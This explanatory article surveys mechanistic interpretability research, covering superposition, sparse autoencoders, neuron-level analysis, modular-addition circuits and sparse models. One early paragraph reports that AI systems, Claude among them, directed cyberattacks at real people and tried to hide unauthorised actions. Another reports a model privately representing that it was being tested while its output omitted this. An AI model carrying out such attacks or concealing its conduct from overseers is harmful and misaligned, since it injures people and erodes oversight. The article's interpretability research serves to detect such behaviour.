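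Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic got some of its best results without following this advice. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it, and only then asked whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team admits that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a task. It attributes such successes partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. Most researchers don't have that access, so they have reason to be more careful with their time, but this doesn't show that two weeks is enough.

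### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's old agenda was to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey said on 3 December 2026 that this had proved difficult, but gave more weight to the need for interpretability in current safety work. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, or which part of its context led it to act. Developers also want to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, and they expect to need to read activations directly as models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

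These questions are much narrower than the ones the old agenda was meant to answer. To explain why a model attacked a particular server, an investigator needs to understand the computation behind that decision, and can ignore most of what the network does on other inputs. The investigator may learn nothing about what the model would never do. The team still does basic science, through research on model cognition and on how training generalises, but it now often describes models at a higher level than individual circuits.

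One of the newer interpretability tools translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model being studied to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with the tool also investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents using other methods.

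*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a sentence in the description to a particular part of the activation, and that the network writing the descriptions may invent thoughts the model never had. The training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description. Two networks trained this way could in principle develop a code in which a false sentence conveys the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. When investigators do this, they treat a description as a hypothesis and can discard it if it fails the test. The risk is greater if an automatic monitor acts on the text directly, and Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

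Anthropic also keeps improving simpler tools. Its Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers by estimating how changes there would affect the output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their new version sorts activations into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning as a result. Researchers can measure this kind of improvement without deciding how much of the model they would eventually need to explain.

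### Studying networks from the top down

DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering after trying it. Hendrycks, a sceptic for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and produce patterns that none of them shows alone. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver who prefers one parking space to the next may be responding to dozens of small influences without being able to name any.

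They also argue that no explanation can be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so summarising the model in a paragraph would mean compressing it more than a billionfold. If that were possible without losing much, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. This is a good argument against a one-paragraph account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against an encyclopaedia-length account that people consult as needed, or a short explanation of one behaviour.

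Their remaining evidence is the field's record of returns, which they call "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision, hardly changed in one study when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that handled one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. These failures justify caution about new claims, but saliency maps don't identify internal computations, so their failure is little evidence about whether circuit analysis can. The article also appeared in May 2025, before Gao and colleagues' work on sparse models and Anthropic's audits with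 natural language autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and measure and change them directly. They call this representation engineering and say it has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to use dangerous knowledge. They point out that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the overall organisation matters more than any one component. But this could also happen because several components can do the same job, as the ablation experiments indicate, and in that case it would still be worth finding out what each one does.

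In practice, this programme overlaps with DeepMind's, since both rely heavily on steering and on directions in activation space, but the two differ over exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that a simplified explanation loses the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the danger often lies in those cases. But a direction that represents honesty is a simplification too, and measuring it on ordinary conversations doesn't reveal what the model will do in a rare one. The DeepMind team is willing to ignore the long tail of messy heuristics or to bound their effects. To bound them, researchers would have to show how far the heuristics could change the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested, which is the kind of assurance that Olah and others hoped to get from full understanding.

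## Whether networks divide into understandable parts

Olah's list of features and the DeepMind team's legible structure both depend on a network being divisible into pieces that people can describe one at a time. Neurons are the obvious pieces to try because finding them doesn't require training a second network. They also have an advantage over the individual numbers in a transformer's running record, none of which has to mean anything, because anyone could rotate the record and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. Each neuron applies its function to its own summed input, separately from the others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* therefore calls neurons a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them.

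### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known counterexample is a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Labeling it with both would still leave its connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated functions feeds another with five, the weight between them could serve any of 25 pairings. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues more generally that neurons without short descriptions are hard to combine into meaningful circuits, so researchers first have to transform the activations into something more readable.

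Early measurements of language models were discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used AI to explain neurons automatically and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

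A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so anyone who finds them can read each feature without interference from the other. Superposition means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which mixed responses alone don't prove.

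### Storing three features in two neurons

Take again the three directions that fit evenly into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A network reads how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. When only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is absent. This −0.5 is the interference, and it is the same for every pair of features. If W is a matrix with A, B and C as its columns, the product WᵀW contains all these readings, with 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls these numbers the effective weights between features.

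A function that turns negative totals into zero removes the interference completely, provided that only one feature is present:

| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, the network reads both at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and it reads nothing.

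Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each one is present independently with probability p. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared errors then add up to 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, and the squared errors then add up to 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would make an error of 1 whenever C was present, so its expected error would be p. For features present 1% of the time, superposition gives an error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for the network that ignores C. For features present half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5. Superposition gives the smaller error when p is below about 0.46.

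In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. The features form triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and a sharp transition separates the conditions in which superposition occurs from those in which it doesn't. The researchers added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Evidence from real networks was less direct. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, a Google image model, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing one feature among others for later layers to recover. Support also came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers built to undo superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the model's early layers, where the known curve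 detectors formed a family with gaps. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled the gaps and separated some polysemantic neurons into more uniform features. This is better evidence than a set of plausible-looking features, because the gaps had already indicated which detectors were missing.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

An SAE's input is a list of activations, x, which it has to rebuild from a few dictionary entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta whose running record has 4,096 numbers per position, researchers have used dictionaries eight times that size, with 32,768 entries. The encoder first decides how strongly each entry is present:

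f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

In the classic design, training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

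The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, weighted by λ. Raising λ produces shorter descriptions that leave more out. The designers keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The triangle shows how this penalty can uncover features. Suppose the dictionary contains A, B and C, and the SAE receives B's activations, (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5, sets the negatives to zero and outputs B alone, at strength 1. The reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is λ. Another dictionary could contain the positive and negative direction of each neuron. It would also reconstruct B perfectly, by adding 0.5 of "neuron 1, negative" to 0.87 of "neuron 2, positive", but the penalty would be 1.37λ. The error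 term is zero for both dictionaries, so only the penalty favours the one with the true features.

In other cases the penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "circle" as (0, 1), and most of the circles in its data are red. With separate entries for "red" and "circle", the penalty for each red circle is 2λ. A single "red circle" entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The SAE is therefore likely to learn "red circle" even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

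A larger dictionary has room for more of these specialised entries, so features split as it grows. One entry for legal writing might become separate entries for contracts, statutes and court judgments, and an even larger dictionary might divide the contracts. The objective doesn't set a point at which splitting should stop. Features can also absorb one another. An entry for "word beginning with E" may stop responding to "elephant" once "elephant" has its own entry, because activating both would increase the penalty. Someone who relied on the label would miss this exception, which the SAE created and which may not exist in the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds that splitting and absorption can make the learned features polysemantic too.

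Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can also find different dictionaries. Many dictionaries reproduce the data about equally well, and each run finds one near its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data showed that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is right. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to list all of a model's features, because the list depends partly on dictionary size, the value of λ and chance. It matters less to an investigator who finds one useful feature and checks it by steering.

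The dictionary leaves an unlabeled error, which is the part it fails to reconstruct. In 2024 Bushnaq estimated that inserting a leading SAE at one point in a language model typically reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. These problems and DeepMind's disappointing practical tests led researchers to look for other ways to divide a network.

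### Splitting the weights instead

An SAE describes a network's activations, the numbers that pass through it, but does not directly describe the weights that transform them. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that must add up to the original matrix. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes another, and as few pieces as possible should matter for any given input. To test whether a piece matters, the method removes some or all of it and checks whether the network's output changes.

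Suppose that a matrix doubles each of the two numbers it receives. Its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2). One way to split it is into a piece that doubles the first number and a piece that doubles the second. Another is

- piece 1, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- piece 2, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone don't determine which is better. But if the network only receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the method would choose the second split, because it needs only one piece for each input while the first needs both. For example, given (1, 1), piece 1 of the second split outputs (2, 2) and piece 2 outputs (0, 0).

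The pieces add up to the network's own weights, so together they cover the whole matrix. The same procedure also works on attention heads, which an analysis of neurons leaves out. But the choice of pieces still depends on the inputs, so a computation that the training text rarely requires may not get its own piece.

Linsefors (2026) notes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a recent version called VPD, from the interpretability company Goodfire, found fewer live pieces in a model's neuron layers than those layers have neurons. If the layers were packing in many more computations than they have neurons, we would expect more pieces than neurons. The count suggests that they aren't, but a method that rewards using few pieces might also merge some computations or miss rare ones.

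Linsefors proposes that networks near full capacity use something like superposition in the running record but not among the neurons. The pressure to compress is much greater in the record because all the neurons share it. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) read from and write to the same 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than it saved. If this is right, networks do compress features, as the early critics of neurons claimed, but they do it in the record and not among the neurons, where those critics thought it happened.

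### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that researchers hadn't needed to replace neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two sums, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata judges these two "poles" separately, because the negative pole subtracts the pattern that the positive pole adds and may respond to quite different text. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

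He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these functions were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron would respond to unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

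Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, which had helped persuade the field that interpreting neurons was hopeless. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons cover particular kinds. The networks used broader categories when they ran short of neurons, whereas networks under pressure to superpose features should have mixed unrelated things. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata's essay also reports that layers he forced down to very few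 neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

Cammarata now says the car feature can't have been hidden among dog neurons, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published example. Gorton's missing curve detectors are harder to dismiss this way because they are features that had no neuron of their own.

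The InceptionV1 result is the most convincing part of the case, because Cammarata changed the architecture while holding size and data fixed, and the polysemantic neurons disappeared. It shows that an image model of that size doesn't need them. Showing the same for a language model requires evidence from language models, where the estimates depend on judging what counts as one job.

### Testing neurons in language models

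*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, had already found that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features were unfair. Those studies had compared SAE features with the output of a whole neuron layer, after the layer had mixed its neurons' contributions together. The team instead used the neurons' own activations. They tested subject–verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the highest-ranked, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from layer outputs. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness, about as good as SAE features.

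Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and finding a small circuit for it doesn't show that the circuit's neurons have understandable roles. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of text and what each neuron does, using a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, leaving the rest inactive. For each token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. Loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

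Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier components caused a neuron's strong activations and which later ones used them. They grouped activations with similar traces into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than asking whether two pieces of text seem related, because it is based on how the network processes them. They acknowledge that some neurons are still polysemantic by this standard.

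AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Even at that accuracy, most predicted activations could be wrong. If a neuron activates in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictor is right about 95% of passages of either kind, then in 100,000 passages it would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. Random text also makes the test easier, since the description "ships" would do well even for a neuron that responds only to the *Titanic*.

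In their harder simulation test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted token by token from its description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only listed examples from the data.

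Shone and Dunlap (2026), two Anthropic researchers, studied what neurons contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they point out that a neuron can only add one fixed pattern to the record, multiplied by its activation. In *Part 1*, they translate these patterns into words using the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it adds the name "John", which an automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention.

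Shone and Dunlap tested three objections to neurons:

- A neuron may mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- Representations may change from layer to layer, so that labels from one layer don't apply in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
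- Facts may be spread over too many neurons to read. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

The 1% figure doesn't contradict the earlier findings of polysemanticity, because it measures something else. The "John" neuron still responds to two unrelated subjects, and it has a single job only if its job is defined by what it adds. Someone who saw it activate would know that the model was moving towards outputting "John", but not which John.

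In their practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by fine-tuning. These are good results for a tool that needs no training, and they don't require every neuron in the model to be easy to interpret.

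### Disputes over the numbers

Cammarata warns readers not to take the 90% figure too precisely. It depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two, and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. His "Titanic" neuron, for example, responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%, though from small samples. He thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more than a single score.

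But recursive generalization is a flexible explanation, because an analyst can connect almost any two subjects given enough intermediate steps. It therefore needs an independent check, which saved copies of a model from different stages of training provide. If "do it yourself" grew out of "diy", the neuron should have responded to "diy" first. Cammarata says this pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop, but finding it in selected neurons doesn't show how common it is.

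Tigges and colleagues have better grounds for ignoring weak activations, since they measured the effect of removing them. But they tested only one model, and they did not apply their rule to a shared expert that handles every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

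The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed went up:

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
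| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts show that sparsity in percentage terms is little help to someone trying to explain everything that happens on one token. Explaining the 200 neurons that control subject–verb agreement is a much smaller task, because they have to account for only one choice between two words. The counts don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret, because a model could have 286,000 active neurons with one clear job each.

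Experts may also look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons responded to unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on which word a token is.

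testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results came from. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, so labels that work on familiar text could fail where people most need them. The post suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A useful label should also predict more than someone could guess from reading the prompt. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* in encyclopaedia articles might take part in something else during a jailbreak, and the 95% accuracy against random text wouldn't reveal it.

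StefanHex credits Cammarata with showing that some neurons previously thought to mix cars and dogs respond to a single visual pattern, such as a V shape. But StefanHex was not convinced by the essay's larger claims and worried that readers were becoming too optimistic about the state of the field. Later evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Cammarata's title. Neurons in current language models are far more interpretable than researchers believed in 2023, especially when they activate strongly, and SAEs are no longer the obvious place to start. The claim that 90% of these neurons have a single function is still an informal estimate, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

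### What a label for every neuron would leave out

With an accurate label for every neuron, researchers would still need to explain the attention heads and the connections through which the labelled neurons produce an answer. In the quotation-mark circuit, for example, the labels would cover the two neurons but not the attention head that combines their outputs.

Reading the connections is difficult even when the labels are perfect. In the triangle, a component that reads B receives −0.5 whenever A is present, even if A and B are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that the crowded running record should create such links throughout a transformer. Two components that never activate together in practice can have a large weight between them, which looks like part of a circuit. Anthropic had already found many such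 connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. To study the problem in isolation, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether it improves the prediction. If researchers could reliably identify the useless connections, they could delete them and read the rest. But identifying them requires data as well as weights, and a connection that looks useless on one set of texts may matter on another.

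A label may also not describe what a neuron does at every strength. Researchers usually assume that doubling a feature's activation means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt used optimisation to find these directions, so his results show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is among the model's own neurons. The label "adds John" is therefore a hypothesis about what the neuron does at every strength and alongside any other active neurons, and researchers have tested only a small part of that range.

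## How completely small networks have been explained

Some small networks should be the easiest to explain completely, because researchers can run them on every possible input and choose tasks whose right answers they already know. Nobody can fully test a label for a neuron in a large model, because the label covers an endless range of texts.

### Adding on a clock

In modular addition on a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 gives 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to do this on a clock with 113 numbers. There are only 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113). The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, like a word, rather than as a quantity, so it has to learn from examples how the numbers are related.

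The trained networks place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

7 → (−0.87, −0.5)

8 → (−0.5, −0.87)

Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

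The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because the angle starts again from 0° when it passes the top of the circle.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(a + b − c). If the right hour is 3, it scores 1, while its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. Because these scores are so close, the network repeats the calculation on other circles with larger steps. On a circle where each hour takes up 150° instead of 30°, the right hour still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, 3 gets 2 and the next best hours, 1 and 5, get 1. With 113 numbers on a single circle, a neighbour would score 0.998, so the network needs several circles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda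 and colleagues found between three and eight.

Researchers checked the explanation by splitting the network's activations into waves of different frequencies, one for each possible circle, and removing individual frequencies. Performance got worse when they removed a frequency that the explanation identified as important, but not when they removed any other. The cosine formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

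The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. These networks first memorise the answers in their training data and fail on all other questions. Much later, their accuracy on the other questions jumps, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the circles throughout training and found that they grew steadily long before the jump, which nobody could have seen from the network's answers alone. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the jump to training removing the memorised answers, whose noise had been overwhelming the general method.

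Nanda and colleagues claim to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm", which is narrower than explaining the whole network. About 15% of the neurons didn't closely fit the formulas. The identities also require multiplying two numbers, which a neuron can't do directly. The team showed that the products were present in the neurons' activations but didn't fully explain how the neurons produced them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later explained this for a closely related kind of network. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area approximates the required quantity.

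### Two methods that look alike

The related networks came from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in the training settings can produce a different algorithm. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they add the two positions instead of the two angles. For 7 and 8, this gives

(−0.87, −0.5) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (−1.37, −1.37)

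which points to 225°, halfway between the two hours. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock. For 1 + 2, the halfway point is at 45°, on the opposite side of the circle, and doubling it also gives 90°. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, hence the pizza.

This method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 3 and 9, because their positions cancel to (0, 0), which has no direction. Pizza networks rely on several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. Pizza networks are also less confident on any one circle when the numbers are far apart, while the clock method works equally well at any distance. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They found that some networks ran both methods in parallel, and others did something more complicated.

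An analyst who looked no further than the circles would have given both kinds of network the same explanation and been wrong about one of them. The result shows that an explanation of one network may not transfer to another with the same task and nearly the same design. It doesn't undermine the account of the original networks, which Nanda and colleagues had tested directly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that a more abstract algorithm covers all the variants. If so, researchers could reuse the outline but would still have to work out the details for each network.

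*A Toy Model of Universality* extended the approach from clock arithmetic to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. Rotations round a circle can't represent shuffles, because the order of shuffles can affect the result, which is never true of these rotations. The paper proposed that networks use matrices, which multiply together in the same way that the shuffles combine. A stricter test later showed that this explanation was incomplete.

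### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

The parts of a language model take part in many behaviours, unlike those of a network trained only on modular addition. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate one of these behaviours in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. On average, its score for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as likely.

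They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. The main steps are these:

- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
- At the end of the sentence, other heads collect this information and use it to turn later heads away from "John".
- Those later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

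With everything outside the circuit ablated, the difference in scores was still 87% of its original size. According to the explanation, the model rules out whichever name has appeared twice, so mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the drink made the model score the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

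The circuit explains little about what the neurons do, and some attention heads act as backups for others. When the team ablated the three main name movers, the difference in scores fell by only 5%, because heads that had previously contributed little began doing the copying. Other heads consistently lower the right answer's score. The team included both kinds of head in the circuit, but could not show that it had found every route to the answer.

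"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small was complete by removing the same group of heads from the circuit and from the full model. If nothing is missing from the circuit, each removal should change the performance of both equally. This held for groups chosen at random, but a search for groups that would make the test fail found some whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently. So even for sentences built from a few templates, the circuit leaves out some of the ways GPT-2 small finds the name that completes the sentence.

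### Training a network to have smaller circuits

One difficulty is that an attention head is a large unit that may do several things. Gao and colleagues avoided this by training models with so few connections that each neuron or attention channel could be treated as a unit. They started with a dense model, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. A connection lasts only if it is more useful than the alternatives, so training discourages spreading a computation thinly across thousands of connections. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

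To measure how sparsity affects circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average. Circuits had to reach an average loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. Those in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing only the circuit made the model fail, so its units were necessary as well as sufficient.

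The quotation-mark circuit is one of the easier ones to explain. In a harder task, the model has to keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string, because Python adds items to each differently. When the program creates the variable, one attention operation attaches the variable's name to the token that indicates its type. When the name appears again, another operation looks up the type and copies it forward. Gao and colleagues traced these steps and used them to predict the model's behaviour, but they describe their explanation as partial.

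Most of the rest of the model is also unexplained. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says people can often understand one of these circuits completely with a day's work, but random neurons and connections from the model are generally much harder to interpret. The search procedure selects the parts that do a simple task cleanly, so its results don't show how easy the average part is to interpret. Gao also acknowledges that fixing the other units at their averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing.

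Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method is therefore more useful for studying how networks compute than for building an interpretable competitor to a commercial model. Gao suggests applying it to a small part of an existing model, by training a sparse model to match that model's representations on a narrow set of inputs.

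### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation can show that a circuit matters on the inputs researchers tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a harder test by using an explanation of a network to prove that the network is accurate.

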